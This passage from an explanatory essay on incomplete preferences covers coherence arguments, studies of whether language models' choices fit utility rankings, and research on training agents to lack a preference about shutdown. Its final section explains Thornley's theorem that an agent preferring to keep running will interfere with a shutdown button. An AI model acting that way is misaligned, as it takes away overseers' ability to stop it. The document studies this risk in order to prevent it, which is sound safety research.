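| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his with probability 1/4 | 0% | 80% | 20% |

Under the second agreement, David gets anchovy much less often. The third agreement leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni. Both prefer the third agreement to keeping their vetoes, however strongly each feels about the toppings. Whether or not David gives up his veto, a utility function will then describe the pair's trades. If he keeps it, the pair ranks anchovy and pepperoni equally, above mushroom and below sausage.

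The general argument works the same way. Wentworth and Lorell call preferences strongly incomplete if the agent prefers B to A but does not rank C against either, which is the pattern the small-improvement test detects. The members add a preference for C over A with one probability and for B over C with another, choosing the probabilities so that C comes up as often as before but B sometimes replaces A. Preferences without this pattern can also have gaps, but we can treat each gap as a tie, so a utility function represents them. The members therefore have a reason to keep making contracts until a utility function describes the whole committee.

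Wentworth and Lorell present this as a sketch and discuss several gaps in it. Members who disagree about which offers are likely may not find a contract that suits them all. The members are also short-sighted when they trade but far-sighted when they sign contracts. This is odd for a single agent, but it could describe a designer or a training process that sets the preferences of a short-sighted system in advance.

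### Thornley's reply

Thornley replied to Wentworth and Lorell that their argument depends on the veto rule. He proposed the Caprice Rule, under which the agent compares whole series of trades. The agent rules out a series if another available one has a result that is at least as good according to all its utility functions and better according to at least one. It then picks arbitrarily from the rest. The Caprice Rule is needed because the rule in his earlier post only looks backwards, so on its own it doesn't stop the agent from keeping X when it could get X⁺.

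| Rule | Possible results if Y leads to X⁻ | Possible results if Y leads to X⁺ |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or refuse swaps between incomparable options arbitrarily | X, Y or X⁻ | X, Y or X⁺ |
| Swap only for a preferred option | X | X |
| Take nothing worse than an option turned down earlier | X or Y | X, Y or X⁺ |
| Caprice Rule | X or Y | Y or X⁺ |

Only the Caprice Rule avoids both the loss of ending with X⁻ and the missed gain of ending with X when X⁺ was available. It also removes the reason for a contract. A contract is a plan, possibly randomised, for what to accept. If the agent already rejects any plan when another would be better for some members and worse for none, no contract can offer such an improvement. Wentworth and Lorell have therefore shown that a short-sighted committee has a reason to change, but it could do so by planning ahead, without completing its preferences.

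Wentworth objected that the Caprice Rule requires the agent to know which trades it will be offered. When someone offers anchovy for mushroom, John and David don't know whether anyone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain series of trades as a lottery. Suppose the aid program has an even chance of being offered X⁺ if it swaps X for Y. If it keeps X, it teaches two people to read. If it swaps, and takes X⁺ when it can, it will on average teach 1.5 people to read and help one to reach sixty. Neither plan is better on both counts, so the program may keep X. The member who counts readers wouldn't sign a contract to swap, because swapping would lower the expected number of readers from two to 1.5. If the chance of being offered X⁺ were two-thirds or more, swapping would be the better plan and the Caprice Rule would require it.

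One could still object that the program should swap even when the chance is only even, since it will end up with either X⁺, which is better than X, or Y, which is not worse. But a general rule of this kind, which favours a gamble whenever it might turn out better and can't turn out worse, leads to cycles. Let Y⁺ help three people to reach sixty and Y⁻ help one, and suppose we toss a fair coin. The rule would require the program to prefer:

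- Y to a gamble that gives Y⁻ on heads and X⁺ on tails
- that gamble to X
- X to a gamble that gives X⁻ on heads and Y⁺ on tails
- that second gamble to Y

*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that choices in opaque sweetening cases should depend on the overall probabilities of the outcomes, whereas Bales and colleagues compare outcomes state by state.

That leaves agents that don't foresee their trades at all. Missing out on X⁺ won't lead an agent to change its preferences if it never learns that it could have had X⁺. A far-sighted designer might change them, but Thornley argues that this differs from the coherence argument's prediction that capable agents would complete their own preferences to avoid losses. The designer could also choose to leave the preferences incomplete.

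Filling the gaps in an agent's preferences would not always help either. Suppose a short-sighted agent must take A or B. It is equally likely to be in a situation where taking B leads to a better version of A or one where taking A leads to a better version of B. If it takes A with probability p, it misses a gain with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p), which is 0.5 whatever p is. If the first situation has a 60 per cent chance instead, always taking B reduces the probability of missing a gain to 0.4. To reduce it further, the designer would have to give the agent foresight, and an agent with foresight can use the Caprice Rule.

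### Choices that come to look complete

An agent that avoids losses without completing its preferences might still come to choose as if they were complete. A commenter on Wentworth and Lorell's post suggested that the Caprice Rule gradually leads to this, because each choice constrains later ones. If the aid program gives up a project that teaches 100 people to read, it will afterwards refuse any project that teaches 99 or fewer and helps nobody reach sixty, even when the alternative is Y. Thornley agreed that preferences could become complete in this way, but only after the agent had faced a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

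He also conceded what he called a serious limitation. Agents usually have a reason to protect their preferences, because with different ones they would do things they now consider worse. But an agent that replaces a gap between X and Y with a preference for X will only do something it already found acceptable, so it has no clear reason to keep the gap.

Petersen argues that if the agent knows its decision tree, its preferences don't become more complete as it acts. He gives the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will end up there, but it was equally free to walk towards the water. But if the agent discovers options it had never considered, the options it has already turned down can limit its choice between incomparable ones. Petersen proves a limit on this effect for trees without chance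 events. If we can divide the options into classes, with every pair comparable within a class and no pair comparable across classes, the agent will always be free to choose among at least as many options as there are classes.

This condition excludes many agents with several objectives, including the aid program. A project that teaches two people to read and helps two to reach sixty is comparable with both X and Y, which are incomparable with each other, so the projects don't divide into such classes. Another of Petersen's results does cover the program. It requires only transitive preferences and no chance events, and implies that the agent remains free to choose between options that are incomparable with each other and not worse than anything else.

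Wentworth replied to Petersen that it doesn't matter whether the agent could have chosen a different plan, because once it has chosen one, it acts as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. On this view, all the completion happens at the start.

How far this is true depends on whether the results of separate choices add up. Suppose the aid program will make two choices and cares about the total number of people it teaches to read and the total number it helps live to sixty. In the first choice, it can teach three people to read or help one live to sixty. In the second, it can teach one to read or help three live to sixty.

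| First choice | Second choice | Total readers | Total who reach sixty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three readers | One reader | 4 | 0 |
| Three readers | Three reach sixty | 3 | 3 |
| One reaches sixty | One reader | 1 | 1 |
| One reaches sixty | Three reach sixty | 0 | 4 |

In each choice, neither option is worse than the other, but a program that picks arbitrarily each time may help only one person in each way when it could have helped three in each way. Each of the other three plans fits some exchange rate between the objectives. The first is best if a reader is worth at least three times as much as a person who reaches sixty, the last is best if a person who reaches sixty is worth at least three times as much as a reader, and the second is best in between. With more choices at different rates of exchange, each undominated plan fits a narrower range of rates. If the program can also randomise,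 every undominated plan maximises some weighted sum of the two totals. Over a long series of choices that it foresees, the program will therefore act almost as if it had a fixed exchange rate.

The exchange rate describes the plan rather than the program's preferences. If we restarted the program with the same choices, it could pick a plan that fits a different rate. If it then had to choose between the two plans, a small improvement to one wouldn't make it reject the other, whereas it would if the program valued them equally. We would need many separate runs to see this. Charlie Steiner argued in the comments on Thornley's post that an agent with a memory and gaps in its preferences looks from the outside as if it equally values the options it picks between. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that such choices show much less. If the program refuses to swap X for Y, we learn only that it doesn't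 strictly prefer what the swap would lead to.

Lucius Bushnaq objected more broadly there that decision theory concerns only behaviour, so we can describe an agent that avoids losses as maximising utility whatever happens inside it. Thornley replied that we can't tell from such a description whether an agent that pays to swap ice cream flavours in a circle will stop. As with the traveller's round trip, that depends on whether the agent cares about the flavours or about the whole sequence of trades.

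## Which representations fit the choices of language models

Researchers usually study a language model's preferences by offering it many pairs of outcomes and looking for a utility function that predicts its choices. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted Thurstone's model to such choices, with one utility per outcome. Their results suggested that a language model's choices can form a coherent ranking of states of the world, including morally and politically loaded ones. Later studies have applied stricter tests and disagree about whether the choices fit one ranking, a mixture of several, or neither.

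### One utility per outcome

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, repeated the fitting on seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They used four sets of outcomes. One consisted of policies, and the other three consisted of saving a number of lives from a given religion, nationality or animal species. For each model and set, they fitted utilities to some of the choices and used them to predict the rest. On average, 94.4 per cent of the predictions were right, and the lowest figure among the 28 fits was 88.9 per cent.

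A model can predict choices accurately and still be wrong about the noise. Suppose a language model picks x over y 90 per cent of the time, and y over z just as often, but x over z only 60 per cent of the time. The ranking x, y, z predicts the more common choice from every pair, yet no model with independent, identically distributed noise fits these probabilities, because they violate strong stochastic transitivity. Some of the pairs may also have been easy to predict, since any ranking that favours saving more lives will predict most choices between very different numbers of lives. The policies involved no such numbers, and the average accuracy for them was slightly lower, at 92.1 per cent.

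### Whether the fitted utilities affect behaviour

Zhou and Ackerman then tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they had ranked highly. They asked each model to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents, and translations from Chinese. The prompt promised that if the model's text won a competition, a sponsor would fund a certain outcome. This outcome came from the top third of the model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three language models, which did not see the promised outcome, compared each pair of texts in both orders and judged which was better.

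Across 8,400 pairs, the promised outcome made no clear difference. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality.

| Comparison | How often the first text won, excluding ties | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| High-utility outcome against low-utility outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
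| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Larger differences in utility had no more effect than smaller ones. Texts written for a high-utility outcome did no better than texts written with the ordinary prompt. The models could have done better, since their texts were clearly better when they were instructed to make an effort. Letting the models reason before writing their essays didn't change the result.

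A utility function fitted to choices between outcomes represents those choices. To predict how well a model will write, we also have to assume that it adjusts its effort to bring about the outcomes it ranks highly, and this experiment found no sign of that. The harmful outcomes did lower quality, so the models weren't ignoring what the sponsor would fund. But Zhou and Ackerman picked those outcomes because developers had probably trained models to avoid them, not because of their fitted utilities, so the drop in quality may come from that training.

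Fitted preferences may predict other kinds of behaviour better. Zhou and Ackerman cite a 2026 study by Slama and colleagues, which found that models' preferences matched their advice about donations and the requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well the models performed tasks.

### Utilities in the token probabilities

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and picks a token with probability proportional to exp(logit/temperature). When the model has to answer with a single letter, its choices follow Luce's rule. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) therefore treats the logits as utilities and the temperature as the amount of Gumbel noise.

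This description fits any model exactly if we consider only one prompt. Like a utility function that can vary with the menu, it rules nothing out unless we require the utilities to stay the same across prompts. Buchanan and Foster tested that requirement on twelve models. Without reasoning first, the models chose between investments described by their expected return and standard deviation.

Their choices were transitive, or very nearly so, and they favoured investments with a higher return and less risk. They did worse on two other tests:

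- **Labels.** If options A and B are the same investment, the model should choose each letter half the time. The score for this test is 1 minus the difference between the two letters' shares. A model that picks A 70 per cent of the time scores 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.
- **Irrelevant alternatives.** Adding a third investment that is clearly worse than the other two shouldn't change the odds between them. If the odds change by a factor of k, where k is at least 1, the score is 2/(1 + k). A change from 3:2 to 3:1 doubles the odds and gives a score of 0.67.

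Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not, so the instability affects choices mainly when the model is nearly indifferent. The second score can exaggerate this instability when a preference is strong. For example, if the odds in favour of one investment rise from 99:1 to 999:1, the score falls to 0.18, although the model's choices barely change.

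Any change in the odds between the original two investments is inconsistent with Luce's rule with fixed utilities. Whether it also counts against a mixture of rankings depends on how often the model picks the added investment. If the model picks it 1 per cent of the time, regularity allows the probabilities of the original two to fall by only one percentage point in total. If the model never picks it, those probabilities can't change at all. A shift larger than these limits would rule out every random utility model.

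Buchanan and Foster also measure completeness, which they define as the probability that the model answers with one of the listed letters. A model with no view about the two investments would get a perfect score if it always answered A or B, so this measure can't detect incomparability.

To estimate attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster gave each investment the utility μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is its expected return, σ is its standard deviation and β measures risk aversion. They included a separate term for position bias, the tendency to favour an option because it is listed first or second. In one example, the first investment has an expected return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 10 per cent, and the second has 12 and 20 per cent. An agent is indifferent between them when β is about 1.67, and prefers the first if β is higher. All twelve models were risk averse, but to different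 degrees, so someone choosing from the same menu could end up with a different investment depending on which developer's model they used. Buchanan and Foster also fine-tuned an open model to have particular values of β, and its choices closely matched those values.

### Evidence for several rankings

Chawla and colleagues tested seven smaller open-weight models on four tasks: which of two jokes is funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities has more people, and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items, and the models compared all 1,225 pairs several times, with four versions of the prompt and with each pair shown in both orders.

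The researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong stochastic transitivity on average, and simulated the shortfall that sampling error alone would produce. The actual shortfall was larger in nearly every case. For example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

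They then fitted their mixture model with up to five sets of scores. When the model draws set k, it picks i over j with probability

αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) / (1 + exp(θⱼₖ − θᵢₖ))

where θᵢₖ is the score of item i in that set and αₖ is the probability that it ignores the scores and picks at random. The fitting method also estimates an effective number of sets, which takes account of how often the model uses each one. Two sets used equally often count as 2, while two sets used 90 and 10 per cent of the time count as about 1.4.

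This number was above 1.5 in 19 of the 28 combinations of model and task. It ranged from 1.00 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.89 for DeepSeek-R1 14B on the moral dilemmas. The mixture usually predicted choices from pairs left out of the fitting at least as well as a single set of scores did, with the largest gains on the moral dilemmas and half-lives.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a language model resembles a parliament whose members have different values, because it learns from text by millions of people. The choices of human participants in the moral dilemmas also fitted a mixture. Its largest component, with a weight of 59 per cent, represented a tendency to protect children and pregnant women, and another, with 26 per cent, represented a tendency to protect doctors and executives. Gemma 4 31B's single ranking resembled the largest component.

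But fitting the mixture also produced several rankings on factual questions, where different values can't explain them. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in its main one. The researchers describe this as structured confusion. A simpler description would be that the model is very unsure about Denver and more certain about other cities.

As with the three dice, a single set of average scores can violate strong stochastic transitivity if some scores vary more than others. Suppose x and y always score 2 and 1, while z's score is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The model always picks x over y, but picks y over z only 58 per cent of the time and x over z 66 per cent. So the test rules out noise around a single ranking only if the noise is the same for every item.

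The fitted mixtures don't always account for the violations either. OLMo 3 7B had some of the largest violations on half-lives, even when the researchers considered one prompt and order at a time, yet its fitted mixture for that task had only one component. A single component satisfies strong stochastic transitivity, so it can't account for these violations. On jokes and city populations, the mixture predicted new pairs little or no better than a single set of scores, although most models had more than one component on those tasks. The largest estimates of the number of components were close to the limit of five, and in simulations the method was less reliable with five components than with four or fewer.

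Cycles cause practical problems when developers use language models as judges. Xu and colleagues (2025), cited by Chawla and colleagues, found that model judges can have intransitive preferences, which makes rankings depend on the baseline. Suppose a judge prefers system A's answers to B's, B's to C's, and C's to A's. If C is the baseline, B wins and A loses, so B ranks above A, although the judge prefers A to B. Zhou and Ackerman's experiment avoids this problem because their judges compared the two texts directly.

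### Evidence for one weak ranking

Wasson and colleagues tested how five models compare violations of seven moral principles, including physical care, fairness and loyalty. In each question, the model read two short descriptions, such as a boy throwing rocks at cows and a student copying a classmate's answers, and answered "1" or "2" to say which was morally worse. The researchers used six groups of descriptions, ranked from most to least severe. Within each group, they presented all 21 pairs of principles in both orders, so each model made 12 sets of 21 choices.

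They read the probabilities of the two answers directly from the model's output instead of estimating them from repeated choices. They then tested each set against three descriptions: a single ranking that predicts at least half the choices from every pair, a single ranking that predicts at least 90 per cent of them, and a mixture of rankings.

| Model | One ranking, at least 50% | One ranking, at least 90% | Mixture of rankings |
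|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 of 12 | 6 | 5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 7 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| All models | 36 of 60 | 8 | 13 |

These choices are far from random. The models' majority choices formed a ranking 60 per cent of the time, compared with only 0.24 per cent if a model favoured one side of each pair at random. However, reversing the order of the descriptions changed the ranking or the violations of transitivity in 26 of the 30 combinations of model and severity. In one group, Llama 4 ranked sanctity, physical care and liberty as the most serious principles to violate, but ranked them last when the order was reversed.

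The rankings may also reflect how severe the examples were rather than how the models rank the principles. People had rated the violations of physical care as worse than those of loyalty in every group, which could explain why a model put physical care first.

When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's probabilities over all 12 sets, four of the five models fitted both a single ranking and a mixture. All four ranked physical care first and loyalty last. Gemini's average fitted a mixture although none of its 12 sets did. The researchers call this an aggregation artefact, meaning that averaging created a pattern absent from the separate sets.

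Averaging over sets of choices can produce a fit to a mixture of rankings even when no single set fits one, because opposite inconsistencies cancel out. Suppose a model always picks x over y, y over z and z over x in one set, and does the reverse in another. Neither set fits a mixture, but on average the model picks each option in every pair half the time, which fits a mixture perfectly. If every set fits a mixture, the average does too, because we can combine the mixtures into one. But the average may not fit a single ranking even when each set does. If one set fits the ranking x, y, z and another fits y, z, x, their average can contain a cycle.

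Wasson and colleagues also claim that the averaged rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok match none of those models' rankings in the separate sets. Their results contradict this for GPT-5.2, whose averaged ranking is the same as its ranking in the fourth severity group, in both orders.

### Why the results disagree

Chawla and colleagues reject a single ranking and favour a mixture, while Wasson and colleagues find that a single ranking fits almost three times as many sets as a mixture does. Much of this disagreement arises because the two studies set different requirements for a ranking or a mixture.

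Suppose a model picks x over y 90 per cent of the time and y over z 90 per cent of the time, but x over z only 60 per cent of the time. It passes Wasson and colleagues' weaker test for a single ranking but fails Chawla and colleagues' test. It also fails the exact test for a mixture, because 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2, which is above the test's limit of 1.

A mixture can still predict this model's choices better than a single ranking with independent noise. The closest mixture gives probabilities of 0.83, 0.83 and 0.67, and its squared errors sum to about 0.013. The closest independent-noise model gives 0.8 for all three pairs, and its squared errors sum to 0.06. One such model follows the ranking 60 per cent of the time and tosses a coin otherwise. Chawla and colleagues ask which model predicts better, while Wasson and colleagues ask whether a mixture fits exactly, so both could be right about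 the same choices.

The exact test can also reject a mixture because of tiny deviations. Suppose a model picks x over y and y over z with probability 0.999 each, and x over z with probability 0.99. These probabilities violate the triangle inequality only slightly, since 0.999 + 0.999 − 0.99 = 1.008 and the limit is 1. With only 20 choices from each pair, as in Tversky's experiment, there would be a 79 per cent chance that all 60 fitted the ranking x, y, z. At least three of the eight sets that passed the 90 per cent test failed the test for a mixture. Measuring how far each set is from the nearest mixture would be more informative than counting how many sets fit one.

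#### Position bias

Position bias can create cycles in a model with completely stable utilities. Suppose x, y and z have utilities of 0, 0.8 and 1.6, and being listed first adds 1. If we always list x before the other two and y before z:

- x beats y, because 0 + 1 is more than 0.8
- y beats z, because 0.8 + 1 is more than 1.6
- z beats x, because 1.6 is more than 0 + 1

If we reverse the order in every pair, z beats both x and y, and y beats x, so the cycle disappears. Choice probabilities averaged over both orders depend only on utility differences, so they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if the noise is independent and identically distributed.

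This affects one of Chawla and colleagues' controls. They repeated their test separately for each combination of prompt and order, found violations every time, and concluded that neither prompts nor order could explain them. But holding the order fixed doesn't remove position bias, because the same item of each pair then comes first throughout a test, as in the example. Their main test used both orders, so a constant position bias can't explain its result, but it also combined four prompts, which might each have produced a different ranking. Testing one prompt at a time, with both orders combined, would address both problems.

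Wasson and colleagues used only one order for each of their 60 sets, so position bias could have disrupted a real ranking or created a false one. If they listed the principles in a fixed sequence, a model that always answered "1" would appear to rank them in that sequence and would pass all three tests. Reversing the order would reverse its ranking. Such a strong bias could explain results like Llama 4's.

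The averaged rankings may therefore be less artificial than Wasson and colleagues suggest. They averaged over both the order of the options and the different descriptions. Averaging over order can reveal a real ranking by cancelling position bias, but averaging over descriptions can combine unrelated rankings into one that the model never uses. Their published probabilities are enough to separate these effects, by averaging only the two orders within each severity group.

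It also matters whether we average the probabilities or the log odds across the two orders. Suppose one option has a utility 1 higher than another, and being listed first adds 3. The model picks the better option 98 per cent of the time when it comes first and 12 per cent when it comes second, which averages to 55 per cent. If we average the log odds instead, the bias cancels exactly, and we get the 73 per cent that the utilities alone would produce.

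#### Prompts, first tokens and forced choices

A mixture of rankings can fit a model's choices even if the model never draws a ranking at random. For example, if a model has one stable ranking for each of four prompts, its combined choices will fit a mixture of four rankings. Chawla and colleagues argue that a user's answer may come from any of a model's rankings. If the prompt determines the ranking, however, a user who always uses the same wording will get answers from only one of them.

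Reading the first token gives exact probabilities without repeated sampling, but it captures an answer before the model has reasoned. Wasson and colleagues note that models can reach different conclusions when they elaborate first. The lack of reasoning can't explain all the inconsistency, because Chawla and colleagues still found violations when they let reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 14B finish reasoning before recording the answers. The two studies used different models and questions, so we can't measure the effect of reasoning by comparing them.

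Both studies made the models choose. In Wasson and colleagues' study, the two permitted answers received nearly all the probability, and Gemini gave answers such as "Both" or "Neither" less than 0.1 per cent of the time. This doesn't show that Gemini had a preference in every case, because the prompt told it to respond only with a number. Chawla and colleagues allow for random picking in their mixture, but they assume that within each set of scores, random picking is equally common for every pair of options. A model that picks arbitrarily only between certain options would violate that assumption, and the fitting method might add rankings to compensate.

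### Recognising that a comparison has no answer

Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell when stated preferences don't determine an answer. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and an open-weight model questions about other agents' stated preferences. The test measures how models reason about the preferences they are given, not whether their own preferences are incomplete.

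The models did much worse when the correct response was that the answer couldn't be determined. Some questions asked which of two bundles someone would prefer, given their ranking of the individual items. If someone ranks four items a, b, c, d from best to worst, the ranking doesn't settle whether they prefer {a, d} or {b, c}, because the first bundle has both the best item and the worst. On such questions, all four models almost always chose the bundle with the highest-ranked item, usually without mentioning that this was an assumption. They did so even when that bundle contained one item and the other contained twenty.

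In other questions, the researchers listed comparisons between pairs of items and asked about a pair that wasn't on the list. The answer follows only if a chain of comparisons connects the two items. Claude and Gemini often gave an answer when there was no chain, for example by counting how many others each item beat. GPT-5.2 and the open-weight model often missed chains that did exist.

Offering "there is not enough information to decide" as one of several answers generally helped, but on the questions about chains it also led Claude to choose that answer when there was enough information. So how often a model answers "no preference" when asked about its own preferences and given that option may depend partly on how we word the question.

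These errors matter for an assistant that acts on someone's behalf. If the person has no preference between two bundles, the assistant may choose by a rule of its own and treat the result as the person's preference. The study doesn't distinguish incomplete preferences from preferences that the prompt leaves out, although an assistant could resolve only the second kind by asking for more information.

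### Testing language models for incomparability

Several of these results could come from incomparability. If a model has no preference between two options but must choose one, it might take the first. Reversing the order would then reverse its choice, as often happened in Wasson and colleagues' study. An agent that picks arbitrarily between incomparable options can also violate strong stochastic transitivity, as the models in Chawla and colleagues' study did. But indifference could cause the same sensitivity to order, and a mixture of rankings could cause the same violations. None of the studies tried to distinguish incomparability from these alternatives.

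A small-improvement experiment would help distinguish the explanations. Zhou and Ackerman's outcomes suit it because they include numbers of lives. Let A be saving 100 people from one country, and let B be saving some number of people from another, chosen so that the model picks each option half the time, averaged over both orders of presentation. Let A⁺ be saving 110 people from the first country. If the model picks A⁺ over A 95 per cent of the time, the explanations predict different results for the choice between A⁺ and B.

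| Explanation | A⁺ over A | A⁺ over B |
|---|---|---|
| A and B have equal utility, with independent, identically distributed noise | 95% | 95% |
| A and B are incomparable, and the model picks arbitrarily | 95% | About 50% |
| The model draws one of two rankings, which strongly disagree about the two countries | 95% | About 50% |
| The model always picks the first option | 50% | 50% |

Researchers also need to compare A⁺ with A, because a model might pick A⁺ over B only half the time if it doesn't notice the improvement or if position determines its answer. Neither explanation is likely if it reliably picks A⁺ over A in both orders. Researchers could then estimate the width of any gap in the model's preferences by increasing the number of people until it consistently picks the first country over B.

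The experiment would not distinguish incomparability from a mixture of two rankings. To do that, researchers could add a third outcome that lies between A and B in both rankings, as tea did for the café customer, and check whether the model ever picks it from all three. This test would be easier with models than with people, because researchers could read even a small probability of picking the third outcome from the token probabilities, without repeating the choice hundreds of times.

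Chawla and colleagues' moral dilemmas may already contain some of the data, because some items differ only in whether the same kind of person is crossing the road legally. Suppose a model reliably sacrifices an executive who crosses illegally rather than one who crosses legally, but is equally likely to sacrifice either executive when the alternative is sacrificing an old woman. A single set of scores with equal noise can't explain those choices. The researchers could look for such triples without asking the models any new questions.

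## Training agents to lack a preference about shutdown

One research programme in AI safety tries to give agents incomplete preferences so that they have no preference about when they shut down. Elliott Thornley, who also disputes the coherence argument, describes the goal in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) as an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently.

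### Why a preference leads to interference

Thornley proved a theorem in 2024 about agents that can influence whether someone presses the button. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists its six assumptions:

- **Menu-independence.** How the agent ranks two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
- **Transitivity.** This is the usual condition.
- **Monotonicity.** If the agent ranks X at least as high as Y, it ranks a higher chance of X, and otherwise Y, at least as high as a lower chance.
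- **Indifference between indifference-shifted lotteries.** Moving probability between lotteries that the agent finds equally good makes no difference to it.
- **Backward induction.** The agent predicts its later choices and judges each action by the lottery it leads to.
- **Indifference to attempted button manipulation.** The agent is indifferent between histories that differ only in what it did about the button.

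Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if nobody presses the shutdown button will reliably act to prevent anyone from pressing it. An agent with the opposite preference will reliably press the button itself.

Suppose someone will press the shutdown button with probability 0.5 if the agent leaves it alone, 0.1 if the agent interferes, and 0.9 if the agent tries to press it. An agent that prefers to keep running has a 50 per cent chance of doing so if it leaves the button alone and a 90 per cent chance if it interferes. The last assumption rules out any dislike of interfering as such, so the agent interferes.

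Under these assumptions, the agent therefore leaves the button alone only if it has no preference between the two results. An agent with complete preferences can lack a preference only by being indifferent, and any small change in what it could achieve would then give it a preference. Thornley's proposal avoids this by giving the agent incomplete preferences.

### Preferences only between histories of the same length

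Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, call the proposed condition Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). An agent that satisfies POST has preferences between many pairs of trajectories in which it shuts down after the same length of time, but none between trajectories of different lengths.

Suppose an agent is writing a policy memo that can score 6 or 7 in a short history and 8 or 10 in a long one. POST allows the agent to prefer 7 to 6 in the short history and 10 to 8 in the long one, but it must have no preference between a short history with a 7 and a long one with either score. Raising the long history's score from 8 to 10 doesn't make the agent prefer the long history to the short one, so by the small-improvement test the two are incomparable for the agent, not equally good.

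POST requires an unusually wide gap. The fruit buyer from earlier formed a preference once one option improved enough, but under POST, no improvement to a long history, however large, makes the agent prefer it to a short one.

Two utility functions can represent these preferences if scores run from 0 to 10. The first adds 20 points to every long history, and the second subtracts 20. Both rank histories of the same length by their scores, but they always rank two histories of different lengths in opposite orders. If scores had no upper limit, we would need functions with ever larger bonuses and penalties.

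### From histories to lotteries

Thornley and colleagues argue that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between histories whose lengths it knows for certain, so satisfying POST need not lead it to choose at random between allowing and resisting shutdown. Whatever it does, it should assign some probability to shutting down at each possible time, because no later evidence could raise a probability of 0. Resisting shutdown therefore moves probability from shorter histories to longer ones, and usually uses time or resources.

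It then matters whether the agent would sacrifice anything to change that probability. Thornley and colleagues want the agent to meet a condition they call Neutrality, which we call the no-payment condition because they also use "neutrality" for a measure described below. Suppose two lotteries give some chance to the same set of lengths. The agent must always choose the first if it is at least as good as the second given each length and better given at least one, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

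POST implies this condition only with further assumptions. The main one is that an agent with no preference between several results won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley and colleagues illustrate this with an ice-cream shop that spins a wheel to choose your flavour. If you have no preference between the flavours, you won't bribe the server to bias the wheel.

This is plausible, but it has a consequence for how we represent the agent. Under the two utility functions above, the agent would have no preference about paying, because the function with the bonus favours paying for a longer history and the other doesn't. In fact, no set of utility functions on histories can represent both POST and the no-payment condition by expected utility, because together they violate independence. Suppose we toss a coin and the agent chooses between these options:

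| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option 1 | Short history, score 5 | Equal chance of a short history scoring 4 or a long one scoring 6 |
| Option 2 | Long history, score 5 | The same as option 1 |

The options differ only on heads, where POST gives the agent no preference, so by independence it should have no preference between the options. But if the history is short, the average score is 4.67 under option 1 and 4 under option 2, and if it is long, the averages are 6 and 5.33. The no-payment condition therefore requires the agent to choose option 1.

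Even an agent that meets the no-payment condition may resist shutdown if it gives up nothing by doing so. Thornley and colleagues therefore also assume that for every way of resisting, the agent has a way of allowing shutdown that is at least as good at every trajectory length and better at one or more. They support this assumption by arguing that resisting uses resources the agent could put toward its goals.

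### A reward for varying the length

To train agents to satisfy POST, Thornley and colleagues use a reward function called DReST, short for Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories. The agent goes through the same environment many times in a row, without being able to observe or remember which lengths it chose before. In run number i, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(n − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

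Here n is the number of earlier runs in which the agent chose the same length as in the current run, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the highest total value of coins it could collect at the chosen length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

The fraction (i − 1)/k is how often each length would have come up so far if the agent had chosen them all equally. The exponent therefore measures how far the agent has overused the current length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent always collects as much as it can, so the coins are worth 1 in total before the discount:

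1. In the first run, the agent earns 1 whichever length it chooses.
2. In the second run, it earns 0.9^½ = 0.95 if it repeats the length and 0.9^(−½) = 1.05 if it switches.
3. If it chose the same length in both runs, in the third it earns 0.90 for choosing that length again and 1.11 for switching.

Over two runs, an agent that always chooses the same length earns 1.95. Alternating would earn 2.05, but the agent can't do this reliably because it can't tell the runs apart. If it chooses the long history with probability p each time, it repeats a length with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is lowest when p is 1/2, which gives the agent its highest average earnings, slightly over 2.

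Earlier we saw that no utility function over histories can make a random policy the only optimal one, because a random policy is equivalent to a lottery over deterministic policies. That equivalence fails here because an agent that can't tell the runs apart will choose the same length in every run if its policy is deterministic. A lottery over such policies only determines which length that is, whereas an agent that randomises afresh in each run can vary the length.

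### Neutrality and usefulness

Thornley and colleagues use two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's distribution over lengths:

neutrality = −Σ P(l) log₂ P(l)

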